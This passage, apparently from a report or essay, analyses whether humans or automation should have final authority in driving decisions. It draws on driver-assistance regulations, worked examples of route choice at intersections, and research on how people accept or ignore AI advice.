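A more general challenge to putting humans in the lead is that they may make more errors than machines. In *Reliability or ethics*, Söffker and Shyshova (2025) ask whether it is right to subordinate a more reliable decision maker to a less reliable one. Söffker had argued in a debate published in 2006 that humans should keep final authority in safety-critical systems.

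Söffker and Shyshova list the usual reasons for leaving the final decision to a human. On the prevailing view, only people can weigh moral considerations and be held accountable. People also want to control decisions about life and death, and having the final say makes them feel secure. But Söffker and Shyshova point out that people also influence automated decisions. Engineers choose the decision criteria, the training data and the algorithm's settings, often months before the machine makes a decision. Because that influence is spread across many people, it is harder to say who is liable.

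They support their challenge with an experiment on recognising objects in road traffic under time pressure. People working alone made errors in 15 per cent of cases when they had six or eight seconds, 20 per cent when they had five seconds and 38 per cent when they had ten. When an AI system marked objects first and a person then confirmed or corrected the result, the error rate was between 18 and 22 per cent, depending on the time limit. When the person judged first and the AI then prompted them to reconsider any discrepancies, it was between 28 and 32 per cent.

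Söffker and Shyshova conclude that the AI alone performed best, with an error rate of 11 per cent, but this figure is not directly comparable with the human ones. They derived it from the AI's average precision, a standard score for object detection, while the human figures come from judgements in the experiment.

Their own counts suggest that the AI did worse on the task that people were given. When the AI went first, people accepted 295 wrong results and corrected another 496. The AI was therefore wrong in at least 791 of 3,390 cases, or 23 per cent. After the human decision, 20 per cent of the results were wrong. On this reading, letting people have the final say slightly improved the outcome, although they also made 386 wrong corrections. The experiment shows that people can introduce new errors when they overrule a machine, but not that a final human decision makes the result less reliable.

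### Systems that overrule the driver

Cars already contain systems that act without the driver's consent. Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels, which a driver cannot do with a single brake pedal. Automatic emergency braking slows or stops the car when the driver fails to react to a hazard ahead.

UNECE requires every car approved under Regulation No. 171, which covers driver assistance, to have emergency braking. The assistance system may not switch off or suppress emergency braking while helping the driver, but it may suppress emergency steering under certain conditions.

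A car must also act if the driver stops responding. After increasingly urgent warnings, it has to come to a safe stop. If the car can make lane changes that it has proposed or started itself, it must also be able to change lanes on a highway during this procedure, moving towards a slower lane or the emergency lane where this is possible and safe. In this case the automation chooses a manoeuvre, which matches Rothfuß's description of a follower that can enforce its preference only when the leader is absent.

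All of these systems respond to immediate danger by doing something the driver cannot do or has failed to do. None of them overrules an attentive driver to take a faster road. These exceptions to human lead do not give the automation a general right to choose the route.

### What the road-traffic rules require

The main international treaty on driving is the *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), known as the Vienna Convention. Its Article 13.1 requires drivers to have their vehicle under control in all circumstances and to be able to perform every necessary manoeuvre at all times. Inagaki and Sheridan quote this article and note that if the human must always be in control, a car is not allowed to brake on its own.

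Later amendments reduced this conflict. Since 2016, the Convention has treated assistance systems as compatible with the driver's duty if they meet international vehicle regulations, or if the driver can override them or switch them off. A further amendment added Article 34 bis, which allows an automated driving system to satisfy the requirement that every moving vehicle has a driver, if the system complies with the relevant technical rules and national law. The British foreign ministry (FCDO) published the text in *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and New Article 34 bis* (2021). According to United Nations records, the amendment was proposed in January 2021 and accepted in January 2022.

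Regulation No. 171, which came into force in September 2024, covers cars in which the system steers and controls the speed but the driver has to supervise it. According to UNECE, these systems assist the driver and never replace them, so the driver remains responsible for the vehicle. The driver must be able to override the system or switch it off safely at any time. The regulation sets requirements for vehicles, not drivers, so national law still determines who is liable after an accident.

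UNECE distinguishes three ways a manoeuvre such as a lane change can begin. None is allowed if the system has detected that the driver is disengaged.

- In a driver-initiated manoeuvre, the driver orders the manoeuvre and the system carries it out.
- In a driver-confirmed manoeuvre, the system proposes it and the driver has to agree. If the driver does nothing, the car may not begin.
- In a system-initiated manoeuvre, the system gives the driver enough notice to react and then begins by itself.

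The original regulation mentioned system-initiated manoeuvres, but the section for their detailed requirements contained only the word "Reserved". In practice, the rules provided only for manoeuvres that the driver had ordered or confirmed.

This changed on 26 September 2025, when a set of amendments became binding for the countries and other parties that apply the regulation (United Nations, 2025). According to GlobalAutoRegs (2024), a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the amendments are meant to allow systems that initiate manoeuvres or omit requests for the driver to put their hands on the wheel. In a later proposal, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom say the amendments add the necessary safety requirements for both features (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R79*, 2025). A car approved under the amended rules may therefore start a manoeuvre that the driver did not order.

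If a car announces a lane change and proceeds unless the driver intervenes, an inattentive driver in effect leaves the decision to the automation. To prevent this, the regulation requires the system to monitor the driver.

The driver's authority over the assistance system also has limits. UNECE does not allow the system to begin a lane change, even one the driver has ordered, if it detects a risk of collision in the car's path. A driver who still wants to change lanes has to override the system and steer by hand. The system cannot override the driver in the same way if the lane change requires the driver's order or confirmation.

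A person can be held responsible for an action that a machine started. UNECE requires cars to be designed to follow national traffic rules when they start a manoeuvre themselves, but states that the driver remains responsible whether the driver or the system started it. This weakens the argument that the human must lead for responsibility to be clear. One can still object that the driver may have had little chance to intervene.

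Regulators are still debating how much driver assistance systems should be allowed to do. UNECE's working party on automated vehicles has sent further draft amendments to a vote in June 2026. According to the minutes reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, Norway welcomed the stricter monitoring of drivers but had reservations about extending hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres. Its representative warned that driver assistance could become too similar to automated driving, in which the driver is allowed to stop paying attention to the road.

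## How the follower's information is lost

The leader-follower model loses information in stages. The driver and the automation start with different information about the roads ahead. The follower either reduces its information to a recommendation or cannot signal anything. The leader then decides mainly on their own information, and anything the recommendation left out does not affect the route.

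At the intersection with the bus, for example, the automation calculates a travel time for each road from the length of the queue, the speed of the cars in it and the age of each report, but it shows the driver only a highlighted left arrow.

Better sensors widen the gap between what the two partners know. Rothfuß, Ayllon and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Negotiation Model for Human-Machine Interaction on Decision Level*, point out that radar and data from other cars let the automation detect distant traffic that people cannot. They add that infrared sensors in a firefighter's exoskeleton could detect things the wearer cannot see. The driver, however, may be better at judging the fast-changing traffic close to the car.

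The same division occurs outside engineering. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) describes child welfare workers who make decisions with the help of an AI model. The model may draw on large amounts of administrative data, while the worker has heard the caller on a child abuse hotline. The paper cites field research which found that people often do not know exactly which information only they have and which only the model has. A driver in this position may assume that the car has already taken the bus into account.

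### The cost of a choice

A simple formula shows how much time the lost information costs. For each road d, let L(d) be the local delay, which the driver can see at the intersection, and G(d) the later delay on the rest of the trip. The true cost of the road is

C(d) = L(d) + G(d)

The unit is the 3.6-second delay step from Rothfuß's driving experiment, in which a car blocking the road causes a delay of one step, a bus four and a truck eight.

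Suppose the driver judges L correctly but knows nothing about G. The automation has correct data on G but only an estimate of the local delay, L′, which may be out of date. Each arrangement then picks the road with the lowest value of a different quantity:

- Human lead minimises L(d).
- Automation lead minimises L′(d) + G(d).
- Pooled knowledge, meaning everything the two partners know between them, minimises L(d) + G(d).

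In a hypothetical example, an intersection leads to three roads. The left road is clear, a car is in the way on the road straight ahead, and a bus blocks the road to the right. The automation has not detected the bus. Farther on, the left road has a long queue and the road straight ahead has a short one.

| Delay steps | Left | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local delay, L | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Later delay, G | 8 | 1 | 0 |
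| Automation's estimate of local delay, L′ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Automation's total, L′ + G | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| True cost, L + G | 8 | 2 | 4 |

When the human leads, the car turns left because that road looks clear, and it loses eight steps. When the automation leads, the car turns right and loses four steps behind the bus. If the two pooled their knowledge, the car would go straight and lose two steps. Human lead loses six more steps (21.6 seconds) than pooling would, and automation lead loses two more (7.2 seconds).

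Neither partner's first choice is the best road, so giving the lead to the other partner still results in a mistake, though a smaller one. The best choice is to go straight, which both partners rank second, so partners with equal authority could find it by making concessions.

Rothfuß and colleagues in Karlsruhe similarly give each road one score for its local delay and another for the time to the destination, and combine the two using weights that add up to 1. In their example, the human puts all the weight on the local delay and the automation puts it all on the time to the destination.

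In his thesis, Rothfuß applies this to a simulated intersection. The local delays are 10 for the left road, 0 for straight ahead and 40 for the right, and the times to the destination are 390, 140 and 80. The human's scores are 0.8, 1 and 0.2, so the human prefers to go straight. The automation's scores are about 0.21, 0.57 and 1, so it prefers the right. Turning right is fastest even with its local delay. The human also ranks the left road second, although it leads to by far the longest trip. The scores are scaled, so they do not show how much longer a wrong choice takes, whereas the sum L + G does.

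### What an arrow leaves out

Under decision support, the driver at the invented intersection would see an arrow pointing right. The arrow shows which road has the lowest total in the automation's calculation. It doesn't show how much lower that total is, or whether the calculation includes the bus.

The same arrow can appear when any of the three roads is the best. Suppose the local delays are still 0, 1 and 4, and the automation still misses the bus, so that its estimates are 0, 1 and 0. Only the later delays differ:

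| Traffic farther on | Later delay (left, straight, right) | True cost (left, straight, right) | Best road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long queue on the left route | 8, 1, 0 | 8, 2, 4 | Straight |
| Short queues on the left and straight ahead | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 2, 4 | Left |
| Long queues on the left and straight ahead | 9, 9, 0 | 9, 10, 4 | Right |

The automation recommends the right road every time. A driver who sees the bus and the arrow cannot tell these situations apart.

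The arrow is still useful. If the three situations are equally common, the left road takes six steps on average, going straight takes about 4.7 and turning right takes four. A driver who ignored the arrow would turn left, so following it saves two steps on average. But with pooled knowledge the car would follow the best road each time and need only about 2.3 steps on average. Reducing the data to an arrow therefore wastes about 1.7 steps, or six seconds, even if the driver makes the best use of the arrow.

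To make the best use of the arrow, the driver also has to know how common each situation is. If short queues made up 80 per cent of cases and the other two situations 10 per cent each, the left road would take 2.5 steps on average and the right road four, so the driver should ignore the arrow. Few drivers could know these frequencies, which depend on the traffic and on how often the automation misses a bus.

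*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) analyses this problem mathematically. In its model, a person who knows exactly how an AI system's predictions relate to the truth benefits from any information in them that the person doesn't already have. If the person is instead unsure how good the predictions are, they may be unable to extract this information.

Researchers can measure how much information fails to reach a decision. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) measures this by how much better an ideal decision maker would do with a person's actual decision and a piece of information than with the decision alone. A large improvement means the person's decision did not make full use of that information. Because the method assumes an ideal decision maker, the improvement it measures may be more than a real person could have achieved.

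*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reports such measurements for a task with two possible answers, in which a flickering face was one of the clues. On a scale from 0 per cent for random guessing to 100 per cent for using all the available information, the AI's predictions scored about 65 per cent, people's decisions without help about 15 per cent, and their decisions with the AI's help only 30 per cent. More than half of the value in the predictions was therefore missing from the final decisions. Without help, people did only slightly better than guessing, so the gap could be smaller in a task that they do well, such as judging nearby traffic.

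### Why the car cannot simply show everything

If an arrow leaves out too much, the car could show the driver all its data, but Rothfuß argues that a human leader may then have too much information to process. Rothfuß and colleagues warn of mental overload and conclude that the automation has to interpret its data and present a condensed result. They base this warning on earlier work and do not measure overload themselves.

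If each intersection offers three roads, there are 243 possible sequences of turns over the next five intersections. A computer can compare them all almost instantly. Many would lead away from the destination, but a driver would have to work out which. Drivers in Rothfuß's simulator had three seconds to look at the traffic and the map, then nine seconds to choose a road.

Rothfuß also cites research suggesting that people can focus on about four things at once, and uses it to argue that designers should offer only a few options. Three roads are within that limit, but showing a local delay and a later delay for each road gives the driver six numbers to read. Reading them also takes time away from watching the traffic, which is the one thing the driver can judge better than the automation.

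The car could instead show one number for each road. If the display at the invented intersection gave the later delays of 8, 1 and 0, the driver could add them to the visible delays of 0, 1 and 4, get totals of 8, 2 and 4, and see that going straight was best. Human lead would then do as well as pooled knowledge. The loss therefore comes from combining human lead with limited communication, and a well-chosen summary could in principle prevent it.

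In practice, the driver would have to estimate a bus's delay in seconds and add it in time. The summary would also have to leave out the automation's estimate of the local delay. Navigation systems usually show total travel times, and here the totals would be 8, 2 and 0. The right road would look free of delays, with no sign that the automation had missed the bus.

Totals can mislead even when all the data are correct. Suppose the first of two roads has no local delay but a later delay of three steps, and the second has a local delay of two steps and no later delay. The display shows totals of 3 and 2. A driver who does not realise that the totals include the local delay they can see adds the two steps again, gets 3 for the first road and 4 for the second, and takes the first, which is slower.

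Some information is also hard to express as a delay. The automation may have evidence that a road is unsafe, or its reports about a queue may be several minutes old. Designers could add a warning or a measure of uncertainty, but each addition makes the display slower to read. If Rothfuß is right that the partners can hardly ever share all their information, designers can reduce the loss when the human leads but cannot remove it.

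### The same loss under automation lead

Inga and colleagues argue that replacing the human with the machine, which tempts engineers who see the weaknesses of human lead, leaves the machine's own weaknesses in place. For example, an automation with a dirty camera may miss a bus that the driver can see, and under automation lead the driver's information has no effect.

At a second hypothetical intersection, the left road is clear, a bus blocks the road straight ahead, and a truck blocks the road to the right. The automation has detected the truck but not the bus. The only delay after the intersection is one step long, on the left route.

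| Delay steps | Left | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local delay, L | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Later delay, G | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Automation's estimate of local delay, L′ | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Automation's total, L′ + G | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| True cost, L + G | 1 | 4 | 8 |

When the human leads, the car turns left and loses one step, which is also the best result the human and the automation could get by pooling their knowledge. When the automation leads, the car goes straight to avoid the short queue and loses four steps behind the bus, which is three steps, or 10.8 seconds, more than necessary.

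The driver could touch the left arrow to recommend that road, but this signal carries as little information as the automation's arrow did. If the driver always prefers the road with the lowest local delay, the automation can infer from the touch only that no other road has a lower one. This is consistent with its own estimates, which are zero for both the left road and the road straight ahead, so it has no reason to suspect that it has missed a bus. The same is true at the first intersection, where it estimates zero local delay for the left and right roads. To correct the error, the driver would have to communicate that there is a bus and which road it is blocking.

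Overload affects the two arrangements differently because automation that leads can process far more data than a driver can. But it has no quick way to get the driver's view of the traffic. The driver cannot enter a delay for every road while approaching the intersection, and a car that responds only to touches on an arrow cannot use a spoken warning.

The symmetry may also be temporary. If better sensors made L′ equal to L, automation lead would choose the same road as pooled knowledge and lose nothing, at least when travel time is all that matters. But drivers will never see two blocks around a corner. The argument against automation lead therefore depends on how often the automation misjudges what the driver can see.

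### When human lead costs nothing, little or much

Let h be the road the driver chooses and b the best road. The time wasted under human lead is the difference between their true costs, C(h) − C(b), which one can also write as

[G(h) − G(b)] − [L(b) − L(h)]

The first bracket is the later delay the car would have avoided on the best road. The second is the extra local delay that road would have added. At the first intersection, going straight instead of left would have added one step of local delay but avoided seven later, so human lead wastes six steps.

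Human lead causes no extra delay if no other road avoids more delay later than it adds locally. At the second intersection, for example, going straight would avoid one step later but add four now. The condition also holds whenever the later delay is the same on every road, for instance because all of them lead to the same traffic jam.

Letting the human lead wastes little time if the later delays are similar. The second bracket cannot be negative, because the driver chooses the road with the lowest local delay. The waste therefore cannot exceed the difference between the largest and smallest later delays. If these differ by one step, the driver's choice wastes at most 3.6 seconds.

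Letting the human lead works poorly when the roads look almost the same at the intersection but differ greatly farther on. The driver then chooses based on the small difference they can see, even though the travel time depends mainly on how the roads differ later.

Real drivers are not completely ignorant of later delays. A commuter may know that the left route is usually slow at this hour. The formula can include this knowledge if e(d) stands for the leader's error, meaning the amount by which the leader's estimate of a road's cost exceeds the true cost. The leader then minimises C(d) + e(d). If the leader chooses road x, its estimate for x is no higher than its estimate for the best road b:

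C(x) + e(x) ≤ C(b) + e(b)

Rearranging this gives a limit on the waste:

C(x) − C(b) ≤ e(b) − e(x)

The limit applies whether the driver or the automation leads. A driver who knows nothing about later delays has an error of −G(d), and the automation's error is L′(d) − L(d). An error that is the same for every road does no harm, so a leader who overestimates every road's delay by three steps still chooses correctly. Errors do harm when they make a bad road look better than a good one. The automation fails to account for the bus at the first intersection, so it underestimates the delay on the right-hand road by four steps. This error could have wasted up to four steps, and it wastes two.

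*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches related conclusions for a human who decides with an AI system's advice. It defines the value of the advice as the human's expected loss when deciding alone minus their expected loss when using the advice. This value is never negative if the human uses the advice optimally. It rises with the AI's ability, and falls as the human becomes more expert or as the AI's information overlaps more with the human's. The automation's data on the queue are therefore less valuable to the commuter who already expects it, and ignoring them does less harm. The result also implies that people who do worse with advice than without it are not using it optimally.

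Which partner should lead depends on how often each kind of intersection occurs. Suppose a share p of intersections are like the first invented one and the rest are like the second. Human lead wastes six steps at the first kind and none at the second, an average of 6p per intersection. Automation lead wastes two at the first and three at the second, an average of 2p + 3(1 − p), or 3 − p. The two averages are equal when p is 3/7, or about 43 per cent, at which point either partner's lead wastes about 2.6 steps, or 9.3 seconds, per intersection. The human is the better leader when p is below that share, and the automation is better when p is above it.

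If one partner almost always made better decisions, designers could give it the lead and lose little. Rothfuß therefore limits his models to partners of equal ability, where neither consistently outperforms the other.

Inga and colleagues suggest that the stronger partner should lead on each level of a task. A car that could always identify the stronger partner would let the automation choose at the first kind of intersection and the driver at the second. It would waste 2p steps on average, fewer than if either partner always led. But it would still waste two steps at every intersection of the first kind, because the best road there is straight ahead and neither partner would choose it alone.

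## What people do with advice they are free to ignore

An arrow on the display saves time only if the driver follows it when it is right and ignores it when it is wrong. A driver may reject correct advice (disuse), for example by ignoring the arrow and turning into a queue, or accept wrong advice (automation bias), for example by following the arrow towards a road that a bus is blocking.

In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* attributes automation bias to mental shortcuts. People who use an automated system sometimes skip the checks they would otherwise make. Early research on decision aids focused on this danger. In flight simulations, for example, faulty advice led experienced pilots to make dangerous decisions.

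As the systems became more accurate, researchers began to worry more about disuse. In-Mind suggests that people overrule good advice because they feel they should contribute something, especially when they are responsible for the result. They also underestimate how accurate the systems are, even after seeing the statistics, and may dismiss advice from a machine that they would accept from a person.

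### Why reducing one error can increase the other

Suppose an intersection has two roads, and the arrow contradicts the driver's first choice 200 times. The arrow is right 100 times and wrong 100 times. The table shows how four hypothetical drivers respond. The sceptical, neutral and trusting drivers are equally good at telling right arrows from wrong ones, and differ only in how readily they follow an arrow.

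| Driver | Right arrows accepted | Right arrows rejected (disuse) | Wrong arrows accepted (automation bias) | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 50 | 50 | 16 | 66 |
| Neutral | 69 | 31 | 31 | 62 |
| Trusting | 84 | 16 | 50 | 66 |
| Neutral, with better judgement of the arrow | 84 | 16 | 16 | 32 |

If a campaign turned sceptical drivers into trusting ones, they would reject 34 fewer correct arrows but accept 34 more wrong ones. Only the driver with better judgement makes few errors of both kinds.

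Signal detection theory, a method for analysing decisions under uncertainty, measures judgement and readiness separately. Let H be the share of correct advice that a person accepts, and F the share of wrong advice. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. A higher d′ means the person is better at telling good advice from bad. People tend to reject advice when c is positive and accept it when c is negative. In the table, d′ is 2 for the driver with better judgement and 1 for the others.

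How much a driver should trust the arrow depends on how often it is right when the two disagree. If it were right in 150 of the 200 disagreements, the trusting driver would make about 49 errors and the sceptical driver about 83.

### Advice compared with independent judgements

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared letting a person decide after seeing an AI's advice with a procedure they call the hybrid confirmation tree. In this procedure, a person and an AI system each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person, who also has not seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

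The researchers used ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. Dermatologists had judged whether skin lesions were cancerous, and doctors had classified growths seen during colonoscopies. Other participants had looked for faked videos, false headlines and deceptive hotel reviews, judged whether book and beer reviews were positive, or predicted whether offenders would be arrested again. The researchers simulated the confirmation tree from these data by combining the AI's answers with those of every possible pair of people who had worked without advice.

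The tree was more accurate than people with advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled estimate was 4.45 points. The smallest gain, for the beer reviews, was too small to matter in practice.

The advantage came from the way each procedure settled disagreements:

| Final choice correct after a disagreement | Person with advice | Tie-breaker in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 34% | 71% |
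| When the AI was wrong | 80% | 47% |

People with advice mostly stuck to their own first answer. This protected them when the AI was wrong, but they also rejected two thirds of the correct advice that contradicted them. These averages give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, so people were poor at telling correct advice from incorrect advice and inclined to reject both. The acceptance rates are partly estimates, because in four of the datasets different people worked with and without advice, and the researchers had to infer how many would have changed their minds.

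On average, in every 100 cases, the AI contradicted the person about 34 times, and was right in about 21 of those cases and wrong in about 13. The averages in the table imply that people with advice got about 18 of the 34 disputed cases right, and the tree about 21. A person who let the AI lead and always adopted its answer would also have got about 21 right. The tree's performance relative to the AI varied between datasets, and where people with advice already outperformed the AI, the tree improved on them further.

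The tree also depends on an AI that is usually right. The tree was 10.4 points more accurate than people with advice when the AI was right, and 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. If these differences held, the tree would lose its advantage once the AI was right less than about 53 per cent of the time. The AI was right 77 per cent of the time across the ten datasets.

Berger and colleagues explain the result with a simple model. Let p be the probability that a person is right without help, and q the probability that the AI is right. If everyone's errors are independent, the accuracy of each procedure is:

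with the tree: pq + p(1 − q)p + (1 − p)qp

with advice: pq + p(1 − q)(1 − F) + (1 − p)qH

In both formulas, the first term covers cases where the person and the AI are both right from the start, the second covers cases where only the person is right, and the third covers cases where only the AI is. The only difference is that the tree has p where the advice formula has 1 − F and H. The tree's accuracy therefore depends on how well the second person can do the task, while the accuracy of a person with advice depends on how well that person can judge the advice. With p at 0.7, q at 0.8, and the measured acceptance rates of 34 per cent for H and 20 per cent for F, the tree would be right 83 per cent of the time and a person with advice 75 per cent.

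The errors were not in fact independent. Tie-breakers were right 71 per cent of the time when the AI was right and 47 per cent when it was wrong; with independent errors, the two rates would have been equal. Some cases seem to mislead both people and machines. Even so, the model correctly predicted which procedure would be more accurate in 37 of 41 comparisons.

It also shows that advice failed for different reasons in different tasks. In the hotel reviews, the AI was right 87 per cent of the time and unaided people only 51 per cent, so people could have matched the tree just by accepting more advice. In the book reviews, people were right 88 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. Accepting more advice would not have helped there, and people would have needed to get much better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

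### Why a driver cannot use the confirmation tree

The tree needed a second person in 20 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset. A hospital can ask another doctor to look at an image, but a driver is often alone and has only seconds to choose.

A passenger who is watching the road could break the tie, which helps when the driver has misjudged something both people can see. It would not help at the intersection with the bus, where the passenger sees the same bus and clear road to the right as the driver and knows just as little about the queue two blocks away. The two people would outvote the automation, and the car would join the queue.

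The car could still use one part of the procedure by asking the driver to choose before it shows the arrow. But if the arrow then pointed elsewhere, the same driver would have to settle the disagreement, so the arrangement would again be human lead with advice.

Söffker and Shyshova used this order in part of their traffic experiment. Of the 743 results they list as corrections by the AI, 574 were wrong. Their participants therefore seem to have deferred to the AI too easily, whereas those in the ten datasets deferred too rarely. Time pressure in the traffic task may explain part of the difference. Berger and colleagues warn that people are more likely to default to an AI's suggestion when they have little time and know that the AI is generally better.

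### The earlier evidence on people and AI

The best-known earlier finding comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, an AI system and the two together performed. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, the human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the analysis largely tests decision support.

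The researchers express each comparison as Hedges' g, the difference between two average results divided by their standard deviation. Zero means no difference, and a negative value means the combination did worse.

| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | 0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
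| The same, where people were better than the AI | 0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

People with AI support did clearly better than people without it, but on average the stronger partner, whether human or AI, would have done better alone than the two did together. Tasks in which people created something, such as a text or an image, showed a gain of 0.19, though this was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The results varied widely between experiments, so the averages do not reliably predict how any particular system will perform.

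Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it. They illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was right 73 per cent of the time both at identifying birds and at recognising fake hotel reviews. People identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. They recognised fake reviews 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone.

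The study of the confirmation tree supports the main finding that people gain from advice but miss much of its value. It gives less support to the explanation for this finding, because when Berger and colleagues compared individuals within the same task, they found no systematic difference between strong and weak performers in how well they judged advice or how readily they took it. The same people and AI systems did better when their judgements stayed separate, which suggests that the losses come partly from showing people the AI's answer and letting them accept or reject it.

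A more direct challenge comes from *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026), which re-examined the design of the experiments in the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. In a typical study, people worked through about 30 cases in a single session, had no practice and never found out whether they had been right. Only ten papers included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case.

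Without such feedback, the combination of person and machine tended to do worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.17), while the estimate with feedback was 0.12. Neither estimate was clearly different from zero, and the evidence for a difference between them was weak. No experiment had compared the same task with and without feedback, so something else about those ten papers could explain the result. The original average may be too low for people who use a system for months and can see how it performs, but the reanalysis doesn't overturn the meta-analysis.

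### Do drivers follow recommendations?

Few of these experiments resemble driving, where a person acts on the advice within seconds and may have a habit or a timetable to follow. Studies of drivers suggest that many recommendations go unused.

The largest was a field trial around Amsterdam, in which about 20,000 people received travel advice before and during their trips. *Evaluation results of the Amsterdam, Netherlands, practical trial with in-car travel* reports that drivers followed half of the route advice they received on the way. The researchers considered this high compared with how often drivers follow electronic signs above the road. The advice took other drivers' travel times into account, so ignoring it didn't necessarily make a driver's own trip slower.

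Route recommendations seem to influence drivers least on familiar trips. *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers to (Not) Use or Follow Recommended* (2019) describes interviews with 17 drivers who used navigation systems or apps, along with records of their trips. These drivers mostly did not use or follow the recommended routes on their daily commutes. The sample is too small to estimate how often drivers in general ignore recommendations.

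Professional drivers also deviate from instructions. *Deploying Robust Decision Support Systems for Transit Headway Control* (2025) reports a field test of a system that told public-transport drivers when to leave so that vehicles would stay evenly spaced. The system adjusted the departure time on 80 of 158 trips, and drivers left within 45 seconds of the instructed time on 28 of those 80 (35 per cent). They complied less often when the instructed time was further from the timetable, and when they did not comply, they tended to leave closer to the scheduled time. The paper attributes this partly to the transport agency's emphasis on punctuality.

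A compliance rate can also overstate the influence of advice, because some drivers would have taken the recommended road anyway. *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* (2026) makes this point with a mathematical model in which drivers who reject a recommendation take a default route, the shortest one in free-flowing traffic. Only recommendations that differ from the default therefore reveal whether drivers comply. If an arrow points right at ten intersections, a driver who ignores it but had already planned to turn right at eight of them will appear to comply 80 per cent of the time.

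An experiment with Google Maps avoided this problem by measuring traffic instead of individual choices. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes how the app steered trips away from about 100 congested stretches of road in each of ten large US cities. For six months, the app switched between altered and usual recommendations from day to day. The altered ones affected fewer than 2 per cent of trips, but speeds on the congested stretches rose by about 2 per cent. Enough drivers must have followed the altered routes to change the traffic, although the result does not show what share did. The alternatives took about as long as the usual routes, so drivers had little reason to refuse.

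Studies of manoeuvres mostly measure how quickly drivers respond. *Driver's Response to Speed Advisory System and Implications on Traffic Performances* reports a simulator experiment in which 21 people received advice to slow down as they approached a bottleneck on a two-lane motorway. They complied sooner when they could see the cars in the next lane braking. Without this cue they hesitated or slowed down late, but still reached the advised 80 km/h. In a simulator study with 78 participants, summarised in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Driving Simulator Study Found 28.9 Percent Reduction in Lane Changing Response Time* (2024), drivers responded 28.9 per cent faster during lane changes with a warning system.

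The speed experiment suggests that drivers respond most readily to advice when they can see the reason for it. This could be a problem for the arrow at the intersection, because the automation's advice is most valuable when drivers can't see the reason.

Some designers plan for drivers to ignore some of the advice. *AI Recommendation Systems for Lane-Changing Using Adherence-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a system that estimates how often a driver follows its recommendations and uses that estimate to choose the next one. In a computer simulation where drivers followed only some of the recommendations, traffic moved more efficiently than with a system that did not account for partial compliance. The drivers were also simulated, so the result depends on whether real drivers depart from the advice as modeled.

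### Would explanations or stated confidence help?

A defender of human lead could blame these faults on the display. A bare arrow gives the driver no reason to trust it, so the car should explain its advice or show a confidence level. The driver could then recognise good advice and reject the rest, which would raise d′ instead of just making the driver more or less trusting.

Some evidence supports this. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, cite a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which found that making automation more transparent had a large positive effect on accuracy and a medium one on speed. In their own experiments, people steered a simulated ship to avoid collisions while an aid recommended turning left or right. The aid was correct on 28 of the 32 trials that needed a turn. In an earlier study with a similar aid, people followed its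 advice only 71 per cent of the time. They readily turned right, as the navigation rules they had learned usually require, but often refused to turn left even when it was safer.

In the first new experiment, Pharmer and colleagues told 72 students in advance which factors the aid considered, including the navigation rules. Compliance was higher than in the earlier study, and people steered more safely. But the researchers had also changed the aid to account for these rules, which it had previously ignored. People may have complied more because the advice fitted what they had learned, not only because they understood it better.

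In the second experiment, half the participants also saw how confident the aid was in each recommendation. This did not improve their trust, compliance or steering. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found that neither explanations nor stated confidence significantly affected how well people and AI performed together.

Four of the ten datasets used to test the confirmation tree included conditions in which the AI gave an explanation. Across 16 of these conditions and more than 50,000 decisions, the tree was more accurate than people who saw the explanations in 11, about equal in two and less accurate in three. For the dermatologists, explanations added nothing to the benefit of plain advice, while the tree raised accuracy by 3 points. The count slightly overstates the tree's advantage, because in three of the 16 conditions people saw highlighted words or examples but no recommendation. The three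 conditions in which the tree was less accurate all came from the hotel reviews, where a tie-breaker was hardly better than chance. The tree did worst there against people who saw the AI's prediction and a statement of the AI's overall accuracy.

Explanations may help people only when feedback lets them check over time whether an explanation goes with good advice. In the reanalysis of the 74 papers, human-machine combinations with explanations but no feedback did worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was 0.30, but it rests on only 24 results and its range of uncertainty includes zero.

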